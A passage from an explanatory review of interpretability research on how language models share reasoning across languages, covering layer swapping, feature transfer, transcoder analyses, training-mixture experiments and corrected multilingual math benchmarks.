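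Switching to English can't explain all of the original gains, though. In Zhao and colleagues' main experiment, Qwen2.5 7B answered in the question's language slightly more often after the edit. Punglia and colleagues used different settings and say they are not reinterpreting the published gains.

Another possibility is that the edit helps the model read the question. Zhao and colleagues changed only the hidden states of the prompt's tokens, not those of the reasoning trace. Clearer states for the question could make the answer more accurate even if the model's inference did not change.

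### Specialists trained on the same questions

Layer swapping also tests the separation, but by combining two models. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on English math and another on general tasks in Swahili. They then replaced the first and last few layers of the math model with those of the Swahili model. The combined model averaged 32.4 percent on Swahili math, compared with 29.5 for the math model and 24.7 for the Swahili model. A single model trained on both kinds of data did about as well, at 32.1. In Japanese, the default swap did worse than the math model alone.

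*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs* (Bandarkar and Peng, 2025), a follow-up study of four models, tested which layers benefit from math training. Training every layer on English math raised English accuracy from 78.4 to 80.1 percent. Training only the middle layers gave 79.8 percent, and training only the outer layers gave 78.2 percent. The results favour the middle layers, but all the differences are under 2 points.

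In these experiments, one model was trained on math and the other on a language. In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) instead compared models trained on the same reasoning tasks in different languages. They machine-translated nearly half a million English questions, reasoning traces and answers into French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili. For each of these languages, they trained two specialists from Qwen3 8B. Both were trained on questions and answers in that language, but one learned to write its reasoning trace in the same language and the other in English. They trained an eleventh specialist entirely in English.

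The specialists that reasoned in their own language scored 1.9 to 3.5 points lower than their counterparts that reasoned in English, averaged over tests of math, science, general knowledge and code. Earlier work had found much larger gaps, often with far less training in the other languages. Most of the remaining difference came from AIME, a difficult math competition, where the gap was 5 to 7 points in four languages and 12 in Swahili.

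Even these gaps may be larger than the true loss in performance from reasoning in another language, because the non-English traces were machine translations of the English originals. Lasbordes and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for this reason.

### A shared middle

To see where training had changed the specialists in the same way, Lasbordes and colleagues subtracted the original model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside its layers, from each specialist's:

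update = specialist's weights − original weights

They then computed the cosine between every pair of updates at each layer. The cosine was low in the first and last layers but about 0.6 in layers 13 to 22 of 36. Unrelated updates would have a cosine near zero, so training pushed the middle layers in similar directions in all six languages.

Some similarity is expected because the specialists trained on translations of the same examples. Almost three quarters of these were math or code, and formulas and code look much the same in any language. But the outer layers also processed this material, and their updates were less alike, so the shared material probably doesn't explain all of the similarity.

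The team next copied layers 13 to 22 of the English specialist into each of the other specialists. For Chinese, they stopped at layer 20 because copying through layer 22 made about 60 percent of the traces switch to English partway through.

| Average accuracy (%) | Own-language trace | With English middle layers | English trace | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4 | 74.7 | 75.0 | 89% |
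| German | 72.6 | 75.2 | 75.7 | 83% |
| Spanish | 72.4 | 74.8 | 74.3 | all |
| Chinese | 70.8 | 71.6 | 73.9 | 27% |
| Swahili | 67.0 | 69.1 | 70.5 | 60% |

The swapped models still wrote nearly all their traces in their own language. A model can therefore use middle layers trained on English reasoning while it reads and writes French.

Only middle layers from the English specialist helped. When the team put German or Chinese middle layers into the French specialist, its score stayed at about 72 percent, so these layers evidently fit but brought no advantage. Lasbordes and colleagues suggest that the English specialist develops better reasoning circuits because the original model's middle layers already lean towards English. The quality of the training text could also have contributed, because only the English specialist was trained on untranslated traces.

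### Why Chinese and Swahili gained less

Lasbordes and colleagues attribute the weaker result in Chinese to the language's distance from English, and the weaker result in Swahili to a lack of training data. Their detailed scores suggest that the causes are more complicated.

The swap added nearly as many points in Swahili (2.1) as in the European languages (2.4 to 2.6), but it closed a smaller share of the gap because the gap was larger in Swahili. The swapped model fell short almost entirely on AIME, where it scored 50 percent and the model with English traces scored 60. On grade-school math, the swapped model was ahead by more than 6 points.

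The training examples averaged about 16,000 tokens in Swahili and 11,000 in English. The team had to drop examples that exceeded 32,000 tokens, so the Swahili specialist trained on 14 percent fewer examples than its counterpart with English traces. The dropped examples were the longest, and probably among the hardest, since hard problems need long traces. English middle layers may make up for some of this loss, but the outer layers still have to produce very long Swahili traces after training on fewer of them.

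The swap also doesn't replace the early layers that process the question. When the Swahili specialist received the questions in English but still reasoned in Swahili, its average rose by 5.5 points. The gain was 3.7 points for Chinese and about 1.4 for the European languages. Poor comprehension therefore limits the swapped models' performance, but it can't fully explain why they score lower than the models with English traces, which receive the same questions.

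Chinese is harder to explain. The swap involved only eight layers, which may have reduced the benefit. But more than half of the remaining gap comes from grade-school math, where the swap helped in every language except Chinese.

| Grade-school math | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chinese question, Chinese trace | 88.9% |
| Chinese question, Chinese trace, English middle layers | 88.2% |
| Chinese question, English trace | 94.8% |
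| English question, Chinese trace | 96.0% |

The specialists could understand Chinese questions and could reason in Chinese. They did worse only when they had to do both. A general weakness in Chinese reasoning would have lowered the last score too. The cause could be something specific to this test, such as the way the models format their answers. If so, better middle layers wouldn't help. The distance between Chinese and English may still matter on harder tests, but one language isn't enough to tell.

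### Transferring features from high-resource languages

A swap replaces everything in a layer, so it is hard to tell which part helped. In *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) instead changed a small set of features at a single layer. They hypothesize that a model already has the computations it needs but activates them too weakly in some languages.

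They collected problems that a model solved in English but not in, say, Korean. At each token of the reasoning traces, they noted the most active feature. They kept features that came top somewhere in the correct English traces but never in the failed Korean ones, and discarded the most common half as probably too general. While the model was solving problems in Korean, they added these features to its hidden states:

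new state = h + α × sum of (average activity in English − average activity in Korean) × feature direction

Here α sets the strength, and the sum runs over the selected features. The averages come from correctly solved problems in each language.

Song and colleagues used this method to test whether the features are, in a limited sense, sufficient and necessary. If the features are partly sufficient, adding them should improve reasoning in the weaker language. If they are necessary, suppressing them should harm reasoning in English. Adding or suppressing random features should have neither effect. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B on 311 competition problems. The unchanged model solved 56.9 percent of them in English.

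| Features selected for: | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target language, no change | 48.2% | 49.2% | 48.2% |
| Target language, selected features added | 49.2% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| Target language, random features added | 47.8% | 46.8% | 52.3% |
| English, selected features suppressed | 54.0% | 50.2% | 52.1% |
| English, random features suppressed | 55.2% | 55.1% | 55.5% |

The evidence that the selected features are necessary is stronger than the evidence that they are sufficient. Suppressing them lowered English accuracy by 3 to 7 points, while suppressing random features lowered it by less than 2. Adding the selected features clearly beat adding random ones only in Korean. The gain in Thai was three problems, and in Vietnamese random features did slightly better. The team also selected the features using the model's right and wrong answers on the benchmark itself, which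 could have inflated the gains.

Other results make chance a less likely explanation. Features selected for Korean raised accuracy on grade-school math in Bengali from 75.6 to 78.8 percent, even though Bengali had played no part in selecting them. Spanish also worked as a source, so the useful features don't have to come from English. The models mostly kept answering in the language of the question, so a switch to English can't explain most of the gains.

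Of the 28 features selected for Korean, 25 were active in both languages. One responds to words for "need", with a peak activity of 63.6 in English and 28.0 in Korean. This fits the hypothesis of weak activation, but this feature may help a model understand the question rather than work out the answer. The method may also overlook features that matter mainly in Korean, because it looks for what Korean lacks relative to English. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) adds that decompositions trained only on English text represent the features of other languages poorly.

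### Compatible layers and a single reasoning module

The specialists whose layers were swapped all began as the same model, so the swap doesn't establish that the middle of the model is a separate reasoning module that any language can use. Bandarkar and colleagues point out that their models would not have diverged much after fairly short training, which could be why they could join layers without any transition between them. Lasbordes and colleagues trained for much longer, but a common origin still makes it likely that the layers fit together.

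The original model was also multilingual, so its middle layers could contain one routine for French and another for Swahili, and the English specialist would have inherited both. The swap would then work even if no one routine handled all languages. The improvement is harder to explain this way, because training in English made the layers better at French problems. At least some of what the model learned from that training must be usable in both languages. It might be a better method of inference, or a general habit such as checking intermediate results.

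Damage can be more informative than improvement here, because disabling a component that all languages depend on should harm all of them. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that removing a part of the weights shared by the languages made the model forget a fact in every language, while removing a part specific to one language mostly affected that language. An equivalent test for reasoning would have to disable inference without disabling comprehension or recall.

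*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes suitable controls for such a test. It removes the directions that carry the answer in one language and measures the effect on another. For comparison, it also removes random directions and directions from a separately trained model. If only the first removal does serious damage, the two languages probably rely on something in common, and the damage isn't just a side effect of disturbing the model.

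The closest existing work on math, *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (Shomali, Victor and colleagues, 2026), looked for weights that three models relied on for math problems but not for general language tests, in English, German, French and Hindi. The four languages' sets of weights overlapped only partly, but more than chance would predict, especially in the middle layers. English had the largest set and Hindi the smallest, which by itself limits how much those two can overlap.

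Setting these weights to zero generally hurt math much more than reading comprehension, but removing about 16,000 of them from Qwen3 4B raised its English math score, mainly because the model followed the required answer format better. Slightly strengthening the weights in the smallest model corrected arithmetic mistakes but left the logic of its solutions largely unchanged, so many of them may serve calculation rather than inference in general. When Shomali and colleagues removed random subsets of the weights, performance fell roughly in proportion to the number removed, whereas a small module with a few indispensable parts would probably have failed more abruptly.

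## How training data and model size change what is shared

In the layer-swapping experiments, only middle layers trained on English reasoning improved the other specialists. But every specialist started from the same model, which was trained mostly on English, so the result can't show whether middle layers need a dominant training language to be shared across languages. Comparing existing models doesn't answer this either, because they differ in size, data and design. A better test is to train several models that differ only in their mixture of languages.

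### Models with more, less and no English

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, by Abir Harrasse, Florent Draye and colleagues, does this with English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The team trained four 12-layer models on web text that was 20, 50, 70 or 90 percent English, with the rest split evenly among the other languages. They trained another model on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English. These models have about 178 million weights each, which is tiny by current standards. The team built their token list from equal amounts of text in all five languages so that English would have no advantage there. They also trained four-layer models on short children's stories.

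To see what the models had learned, they used a cross-layer transcoder. Besides its attention heads, each layer of a language model has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The transcoder is a second network that learns to imitate the feed-forward parts using features:

features at layer i = ReLU(E × input to the feed-forward part + b)

imitated output at layer j = sum over all layers i up to j of (D from i to j × features at layer i) + c

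E and D are tables of learned numbers, and b and c are learned constants. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so each feature is either off or active to some degree. Training penalises the transcoder for having many features active at once. Each feature reads from one layer but can write to that layer and every later one. If an idea persists through six layers, one feature can represent it throughout, whereas decomposing each layer separately would require six nearly identical features.

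An attribution graph then traces a single prediction. Its nodes are the features active on the prompt, and each arrow shows how much one feature directly contributes to a later one. Like Lindsey and colleagues, the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed so that these contributions can be added together. They keep only the features that together account for 80 percent of the effect on the predicted word. The graph's explanations still need testing in the original model, because the graph describes the imitation, which captured somewhat more than 70 percent of the variation in the feed-forward outputs.

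### A shared middle without English

For each feature, Harrasse and colleagues counted how many text sequences in each language activated it, and turned the counts into a score:

score = −(sum of p × log p over the five languages) / log 5

Here p is a language's share of the sequences that activate the feature. A feature that responds equally to all five languages scores 1, one that responds equally to two scores 0.43, and one that responds to a single language scores 0.

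The average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output, whether English made up 20 or 90 percent of the training text. The model trained without English showed the same pattern, peaking at layers 5 and 6. No language dominated that model's training, so the middle layers can become shared across languages without English or another dominant language.

Harrasse and colleagues call the shared middle an architectural property, but their experiment doesn't fully support this. They mainly varied the data, and their four-layer models had about the same score at every layer, which suggests that the pattern also needs some depth. A high score shows only that a feature is active in many languages. The attribution graphs are better evidence that a feature contributes to the answer. The middle-layer groups of features that contributed were largely multilingual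 when the models completed lists of seasons or weekdays, but mostly specific to one language when they predicted prepositions.

Languages may also come to resemble each other inside models because they describe the same world. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, using separate models each trained on a single language. They used about 4,000 translated sentence pairs to fit a rotation, which changes a vector's coordinates but preserves all distances and angles. After rotation, 89 percent of sentences had a hidden state in one model that was closest to their translation's hidden state in the other, compared with 0.2 percent before.

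They then used the same rotation for activation patching, inserting the English model's rotated states for a country into the German model as it completed a sentence about a different country's capital. The English model's answer became more likely in 85 percent of cases, compared with 98 percent for states from the German model itself and about 50 percent for random states. For the other four target languages, the rotated states made the answer more likely at least 66 percent of the time. A rise in probability doesn't always change the answer, so this is a weaker result than the concept swaps within one model. But it shows that models can develop compatible representations of facts without sharing any weights or training text.

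Representations can be compatible without forming a shared component. Without the rotation, the English states did worse than random ones. Training a single model on both languages creates pressure against this mismatch, because a feature that works in both can be trained on twice as much text.

If the shared space came from English, the model should also have English concepts before it has shared ones. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) looked for this order in 26 training snapshots of EuroLLM 1.7B, whose training text was half English for most of its training. It repeated the word-swapping experiment of Dumas and colleagues at each snapshot, using either English states or states averaged over translation prompts without English. The English states had a small early advantage when the output was English. For Chinese and Russian output, the averaged states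 worked as well or better. There was no clear stage at which the model had English concepts but not shared ones.

### How the mixture shapes the middle

The training mixture can still affect how close the shared middle layers are to English. Harrasse and colleagues report that the overlap between other languages' characteristic features and those of English rose from 77 to 84 percent as the share of English in the training data grew. An increase is plausible, but the percentages are hard to interpret. The team counted a feature as characteristic of a language if at least half the sequences that activated it were in that language. By that rule, a feature could belong to two languages only if each supplied exactly half the sequences, so the overlap should be close to zero.

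Training on another language can also change how a model represents English. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 models of 310 million weights, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight languages. They aligned pairs of models using 3,000 common English words, then compared the positions of 1,000 other English concepts on 50 scales, such as where "wedding dress" lay between red and white. Bilingual models differed more from English-only models than English-only models did from each other, and the differences were largest in the middle layers. This held when both models were trained on the same amount of English. The shared middle layers therefore depend on the training languages even when they represent English, although associations with colours and customs would be expected to vary more with language than multiplication does.

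Adding English training data does not necessarily harm a model's performance in other languages. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) kept the amount of non-English text fixed and added English until it made up 60 percent of the mixture. Performance in the other languages hardly changed. But a developer with a fixed budget may have to cut text in other languages to make room for English, and losing that text could harm performance in those languages.

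### Why other languages still do worse

Harrasse and colleagues' model still did better in English when each language made up 20 percent of its training data. If the languages share the middle layers, the difference may arise when the model processes the input or produces the output.

The team found a small set of features in the last layers that help determine which language the model writes in. Some are active on more than half of all tokens in their language. The model can compute them from early features and the input tokens, so information about the language can bypass much of the shared processing. When the team switched off these features for one language and added those of another, the right word in the new language moved far up the model's ranking of predictions, but getting it to first place usually required further changes. English had fewer of these features, perhaps because it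 is the default and needs less of a signal.

To find out what held the other languages back, they gave copies of a model extra training in Arabic, Chinese or German and looked at which features changed. They propose three causes.

- The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, breaks up Arabic badly. It uses 1.97 tokens per Arabic word and 1.53 per English word, and 89 percent of the Arabic pieces carry no meaning of their own, compared with 58 percent in English. The verb "tafaqad" ("inspect") becomes "taf" and "qad". The first few layers then have to reassemble words before they can process meaning. Arabic had a fair share of the token list, so the problem seems to come from how Arabic builds words.
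- Groups of features in the middle layers respond weakly, as the men-and-women group did in the Arabic antonym mistake. That group was missing from the Arabic graph when training was 90 percent English, but appeared once English fell to 50 percent.
- The late features that promote words in the right language are too dim. The largest changes during extra training were in the last layers, where the altered features became stronger.

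The tokenizer evidence is the most direct. The other two explanations depend partly on interventions that corrected wrong answers. The team turned up the men-and-women group, turned down a competing group that merely copied "men", and tried strengths of up to 30 in each direction. With so much freedom to search, finding a correct answer doesn't establish that weak activation caused the mistake. Improvement after extra training shows what can be improved, which may differ from what caused the gap. The training helped the early layers assemble words in Arabic and German but seemed to do the opposite in Chinese, so one explanation may not fit all three languages.

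### Models with other main languages

The shared middle layers don't have to lean towards English. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) made an early comparison by applying the logit lens to Llama 2 and two models built for Japanese. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) used the same method to compare Aya 23 with a mostly English model and one adapted to Chinese.

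| Model | Training text | Languages favoured in intermediate layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 90% English, 0.1% Japanese | English |
| Swallow 13B | Llama 2 plus 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp 13B | half English, half Japanese | Japanese for Japanese and Chinese output, English for French |
| Llama 3.1 8B | mostly English | English |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 7B | Llama 2 plus a large amount of Chinese | Chinese |
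| Aya 23 8B | 23 languages, fairly balanced | several, with English strongest |

Swallow shows that a language's total share of the training text is a poor guide to its prominence in the middle layers. About 86 percent of Swallow's training text was English, counting Llama 2's original two trillion tokens, but a comparatively short period of Japanese training at the end was enough to make Japanese prominent in those layers.

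LLM-jp tended to use whichever of its main languages was closer to the output. Swallow didn't always do this. When it translated between French and Chinese, Japanese was more prominent when the output was French, and Zhong and colleagues could not explain why. Some of the differences could also come from the models' vocabularies, which limit what the lens can show. LLM-jp's vocabulary has about three times as many tokens as Llama 2's.

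In Aya 23, Japanese words appeared at layers 20 to 27 while the model translated from English to Chinese. English was still the strongest language, but it was also the input language. Trinley and colleagues think Aya draws on related languages. Chinese and Japanese are not closely related, but they share many written characters, so the Japanese words may reflect this overlap more than an intermediate step in Japanese. Across 54 translation tasks, Aya's readings differed significantly from Llama 3.1's for most of the 13 languages tested.

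The language of the middle layers may also influence content. Zhong and colleagues asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the month when the Japanese school year starts (April). The middle layers at first favoured answers from the culture of the model's internal language, and later layers shifted towards the correct answer. The set of questions was small, but the result suggests how a bias towards English could cause factual errors. Arithmetic should be less affected because it doesn't vary by country.

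### Shared neurons in newer models

Newer models are better at languages other than English. They may have learned each language separately or share more between languages. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 9 billion weights, in English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German.

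In this study, a neuron is a single row or column in one of the model's weight matrices. A neuron is related to a language if setting it to zero changes the model's output by more than a fixed amount, tested on 1,000 sentences in that language. It is shared if it passes this test in all six languages, and exclusive to a language if it passes in that language but not in all six. Each group made up about 0.3 percent of a typical model's neurons.

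Among models of similar size, the ratio of shared to exclusive neurons rose from one generation to the next, and its correlation with multilingual test scores averaged 0.92. The definitions could explain part of this. A neuron that matters in five languages but not in Swahili counts as exclusive. If a newer model learns Swahili better and uses that neuron for it too, the neuron counts as shared, even if nothing has changed in the other five languages.

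Chen and colleagues tested how much the two groups matter by removing each one and measuring the rise in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

importance = rise in perplexity per shared neuron removed / rise per exclusive neuron removed

In older models, such as the first Llama and Qwen 1.5, the two kinds of neuron mattered about equally. In Qwen 2.5, removing the shared neurons often did several orders of magnitude more damage than removing the other kind, in every language. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

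Perplexity exaggerates the contrast because it grows exponentially as predictions get worse. Suppose removing one group raises it from 10 to 1,000 and removing the other raises it from 10 to 20. The first rise is 99 times as large, but the rise in loss, the average negative log probability per token that training minimises, is only about 7 times as large. The trend across generations is still evidence that newer models depend heavily on something their languages have in common. Chen and colleagues call it abstract thought, but a neuron that the model needs to produce any text at all would pass the same perplexity test as one that makes inferences.

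Chen and colleagues also trained selected neurons on ordinary text and then tested the models on school math. In Llama 3.2 3B, training the shared neurons raised scores most, by 5.7 points, compared with 3.6 for the exclusive ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, where removing shared neurons did more damage, training the exclusive neurons raised scores by 4.0 points, more than training the shared ones did. They infer that the larger model's shared neurons were already well trained, which would mean that its remaining weakness lies in handling particular languages.

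### Larger models and the language of the prompt

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They gave three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 multiple-choice questions in many languages. At every fourth layer, they used the logit lens to compare the probability of the answers' text in the prompt's language with that of the English translations:

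lean = log(probability in the prompt's language / probability in English)

A positive number means the prompt's language is ahead. In Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, English was ahead in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 27B, the prompt's language was ahead from layer 22 on, and the two larger Qwen models also leaned towards it.

Lim and colleagues found a similar pattern without the lens, by plotting the hidden states for 50 reading questions along the directions in which they varied most. In Gemma 2 9B, most languages overlapped between layers 18 and 38. In the 27B model, they overlapped only partly, between layers 14 and 26, and then separated into clusters. Steering towards English improved the smaller models' answers more than the larger models'. Lim and colleagues conclude that small models have to work in a shared space close to English, while large ones have enough capacity to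 process languages separately.

The lens result has a weakness because the prompts listed the possible answers in the prompt's language. A model could make those words more likely by copying them, but it had to translate to produce the English versions. Wendler and colleagues had already found that copied Chinese words appeared as early as their English equivalents. If larger models are better at copying, they will seem to think more in the prompt's language. The plots avoid this problem, but, as with Martins and Dunn's sorting test, separate clusters don't rule out a smaller shared part.

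### How far the two findings conflict

Some of the conflict disappears because the studies compare and measure different things. Chen and colleagues report their main trend across generations of similarly sized models, while Lim and colleagues compare sizes within a generation. Chen's group measured the damage from removing a tiny fraction of neurons, while Lim's group examined which language the whole hidden state resembles. The two results can both hold for the same model. Qwen 2.5 7B, which appears in both studies, depends heavily on its shared neurons, yet its hidden states lean towards the prompt's language.

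The choice of measure can reverse the answer for a single model. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) compared lenses, which turn hidden states into words, with a method that does not. At each layer, this method fits a bell-shaped distribution to each language's hidden states, then estimates which distribution a new state most likely came from. On the same states from Llama 3.1, the logit lens strongly favoured English, while the other method already favoured the languages of the task. The logit lens showed strong competition from English in Llama 2, less in Aya 23 and least in Apertus, a more multilingual model.

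Lim and colleagues used the same methods on small and large models and still found a difference, so differing measures can't explain everything. Larger models may keep more information in a form specific to each language without sharing less. Lindsey and colleagues found more shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, and *ATLAS* (2025) found that larger models transfer more between languages and are less affected by interference between them. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) also found that facts transfer better in larger models, though the gains shrink as size increases. On math problems, *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* reports that larger models show the correct answer earlier in their intermediate layers, which could come from better use of a shared space or from greater skill.

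Lim and colleagues suggest that relying less on English harms large models less mainly because these models can store and retrieve facts separately in each language. Such a model could still use the same routine for multiplication in every language. Their questions tested reading, general knowledge and common sense, so the results don't show whether large models also do arithmetic separately in each language. A more direct test would be to swap the intermediate results of arithmetic between languages in several sizes of one model family.

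## Whether reasoning transfers once knowledge and comprehension are separated out

Models usually solve fewer problems in other languages than in English, even when the problems are translations of each other. Researchers can measure this gap without looking inside the model, and it is the oldest reason to suspect that a model's reasoning depends on English. But the gap is easy to misread, because factors other than reasoning can cause a model to fail on a Swahili problem.

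### The gap on translated math problems

*Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) introduced Multilingual Grade School Math (MGSM), the test behind many of the school-math scores in this field. Professional translators put 250 English word problems into ten languages, including French, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. Large models of the time could solve multi-step problems even in languages that made up less than 0.01 percent of their training text, but not reliably. PaLM, Google's largest model in 2022, averaged 55 percent.

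Newer models average more than 90 percent on MGSM, so flaws in the test now matter. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) ran it on eleven models. GPT-5 scored 97.6 percent in English and 95.2 in Swahili, but only 80.0 in French. Since French has far more training text than Swahili, the researchers checked the questions and the scoring for errors.

The standard scoring program and the translated questions both had faults. The program read the French "2.000", which means two thousand, as 2, and marked correct answers in Bengali numerals as wrong. One German translation changed a discount on every second glass to a discount on each additional glass. Another question asked how many girls were in the scouts, when the original asked how many were not.

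| Accuracy (%), before → after corrections | English | French | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 99.6 | 80.0 → 98.4 | 94.4 → 99.2 | 95.2 → 98.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.8 → 99.6 | 88.4 → 100 | 95.6 → 99.2 | 93.2 → 98.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.4 → 100 | 86.8 → 98.0 | 45.2 → 91.2 | 86.4 → 91.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.6 → 99.6 | 84.4 → 97.6 | 82.4 → 94.8 | 75.6 → 81.2 |

After the corrections, Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores in its best and worst languages differed by 2 points, or five questions. Smaller models still had real gaps, such as 18 points between English and Swahili for gpt-oss-20b.

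The corrections may have made the gaps look a little too small. Peter and colleagues retranslated a question when most of the strong models failed it, and again if models still failed the new version. This removes bad translations, but it could also replace a good translation with one that is easier for models. The scoring fix doesn't have this problem, and it accounts for 10 of the 18.4 points that GPT-5 gained in French.

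For 2026 models, Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives scores on Global-MMLU, a translated multiple-choice test that mixes knowledge with reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 99.2 percent of its English score in Swahili and 98.5 percent in Yoruba. The less capable Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 94.0 and 87.0 percent. Anthropic left out up to 1.7 percent of the questions behind each score, because a safety filter blocked them or the model gave no answer. This share is about as large as Fable's gap between English and Yoruba, so that gap is clearly small, but its exact size is uncertain.

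School problems take only a few steps, which may hide small weaknesses. *XLGoBench* (2026) uses puzzles solvable by repeating a simple procedure, and it finds gaps between languages in some of the largest models. Repetition magnifies small differences. A model that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time in English and 99.5 percent in another language would finish a 100-step puzzle correctly about 90 percent of the time in English and 61 percent in the other language. The extra errors could just as easily come from misreading or miscopying words as from faulty inferences.

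Some demanding puzzles produce no gap between languages. *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini on puzzles that require matching people with their houses and habits using a list of clues. The model's skill seemed to carry over between English and Danish, and from puzzles about houses to puzzles about Danish open sandwiches. But Danish is closely related to English, so this is an easy case.

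### Splitting accuracy into two parts

A simple formula shows why a gap alone doesn't reveal language-specific reasoning:

accuracy = share of problems understood × share solved once understood

Take an invented model with these values:

English: 0.98 × 0.92 = 0.90

Swahili: 0.68 × 0.88 = 0.60

The gap between the English and Swahili scores is 0.30. If the model understood Swahili as well as English, it would solve 0.98 × 0.88 = 0.86 of the Swahili problems, and the gap would shrink to 0.04. Comprehension accounts for nearly all of the gap, although the scores alone would look the same if the model understood every problem and reasoned badly in Swahili.

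The formula assumes that the model never solves a problem it has misread. Models sometimes do, because not every detail matters and some errors can be corrected by guessing. One German MGSM question had "Thursday" where the original had "Tuesday", and most models still gave the right answer. If the hypothetical model solved a tenth of the problems it misread, the same scores would mean it solved only 0.83 of the Swahili problems it understood. With equal understanding, the gap would then be 0.08, twice as large as before.

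The problems a model understands in Swahili may also be the easier ones, with short sentences and common words. If so, 0.88 overstates how well it reasons in Swahili, and the fair comparison is its English score on the same problems, which might be 0.95 rather than 0.92.

The formula has no term for recalled facts either, so researchers who want to study inference alone need knowledge-free problems.

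### Training in one language and testing in another

Hu and colleagues built a set of such problems, all multiple-choice, from templates that they translated into ten languages. There were three kinds.

- Arithmetic, such as adding 11 and 645.
- Operations on lists of words, such as swapping the second and fifth words and then deleting the second.
- Logic with made-up categories. From "Alex is Aurora Vale" and a rule that everything Aurora Vale is also Omicron Delta, it follows that Alex is Omicron Delta.

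They trained models on these problems in one language, usually English, and tested them in the others. The models did poorly before training, so most of what they could do afterwards in, say, Chinese must have come from the English examples. To measure this, the team used a transfer ratio:

transfer ratio = (share of questions right in English that are also right in the other language − chance) / (1 − chance)

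Suppose a model gets 80 four-option questions right in English and 76 of those 80 right in Chinese. The share also right in Chinese is 0.95 and chance is 0.25, so the ratio is (0.95 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 93 percent. A ratio of 100 percent would mean that the model got all 80 right in Chinese too.

For seven of the nine other languages, the transfer ratio was often above 90 percent and sometimes close to 100. The exceptions depended on the model, and the clearest were Arabic and Hebrew in models that were weak in both. The language of the training examples made no significant difference. Llama 2 had about the same transfer ratios after training in Arabic or Hebrew as after training in German or Chinese. So a model that is weak in Arabic can apparently learn a skill from Arabic examples and use it in other languages, but has trouble applying a skill learned in English to Arabic questions.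 This asymmetry is easier to explain if the skill is shared across languages and the model comprehends Arabic poorly than if each language has its own skill.

To test how having to recall facts affects transfer, the team used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. The dataset includes the relevant facts from Wikipedia, so the team could give the model all, some or none of them. In every model and language, transfer was significantly better with all the facts than with none. In Llama 2, it fell steadily as the team supplied fewer facts. The questions and the inferences they required stayed the same, so the difference must come mainly from having to recall the facts. Supplying facts also makes questions easier, but the transfer ratio partly allows for this because it counts only questions the model got right in English.

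The team also looked inside Llama 2. For each question, they found the neurons that were strongly active at its last token and computed

overlap = number of languages × neurons active in all of them / total of the active neurons in each language

If 100 neurons are active in English, 80 in French and 60 in both, the overlap is 2 × 60/180, or 0.67. With ten languages the measure is strict, because it counts only neurons active in all ten. Overlap and the cosine similarity of the hidden states were both significantly higher for problems that needed no recalled facts than for questions that tested recall. The difference was largest in layers 6 to 25 of 32. Training on the reasoning problems raised both measures for those problems, but training on the recall questions didn't raise them and sometimes lowered them.

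Hu and colleagues propose that a model reasons with the same neurons in every language but stores facts in neurons that differ by language. The transfer results are better evidence for shared reasoning neurons than the neuron counts are. The reasoning problems came from fixed templates, and the arithmetic ones contained the same digits in every language, so their hidden states would probably be more alike than those of ordinary questions however the model processed them. The team compared types of task but had no baseline of unrelated questions. They acknowledge that they didn't identify particular neurons for reasoning or facts.

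The models were all small and are now old: 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 2, Mistral, Qwen 1.5 and BLOOMZ, a relative of BLOOM. An even earlier study, *Language Versatilists vs. Specialists* (Ye, Tao and Kong, 2023), pointed in the same direction. It trained the first Llama model and BLOOM on several kinds of English problem and found that logical reasoning transferred better than the other kinds, though the difference shrank in larger models. On school math, Llama scored 27.2 percent in English, 18.0 in French and 7.2 in Chinese. It beat BLOOM by 4 points in French, although BLOOM had learned from about 50 times as much French text. BLOOM did slightly better in Chinese, which was almost absent from Llama's training text. Being good at math in English helped Llama in French, which it knew a little, but could not make up for knowing almost no Chinese.

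### Imitation and trial and error

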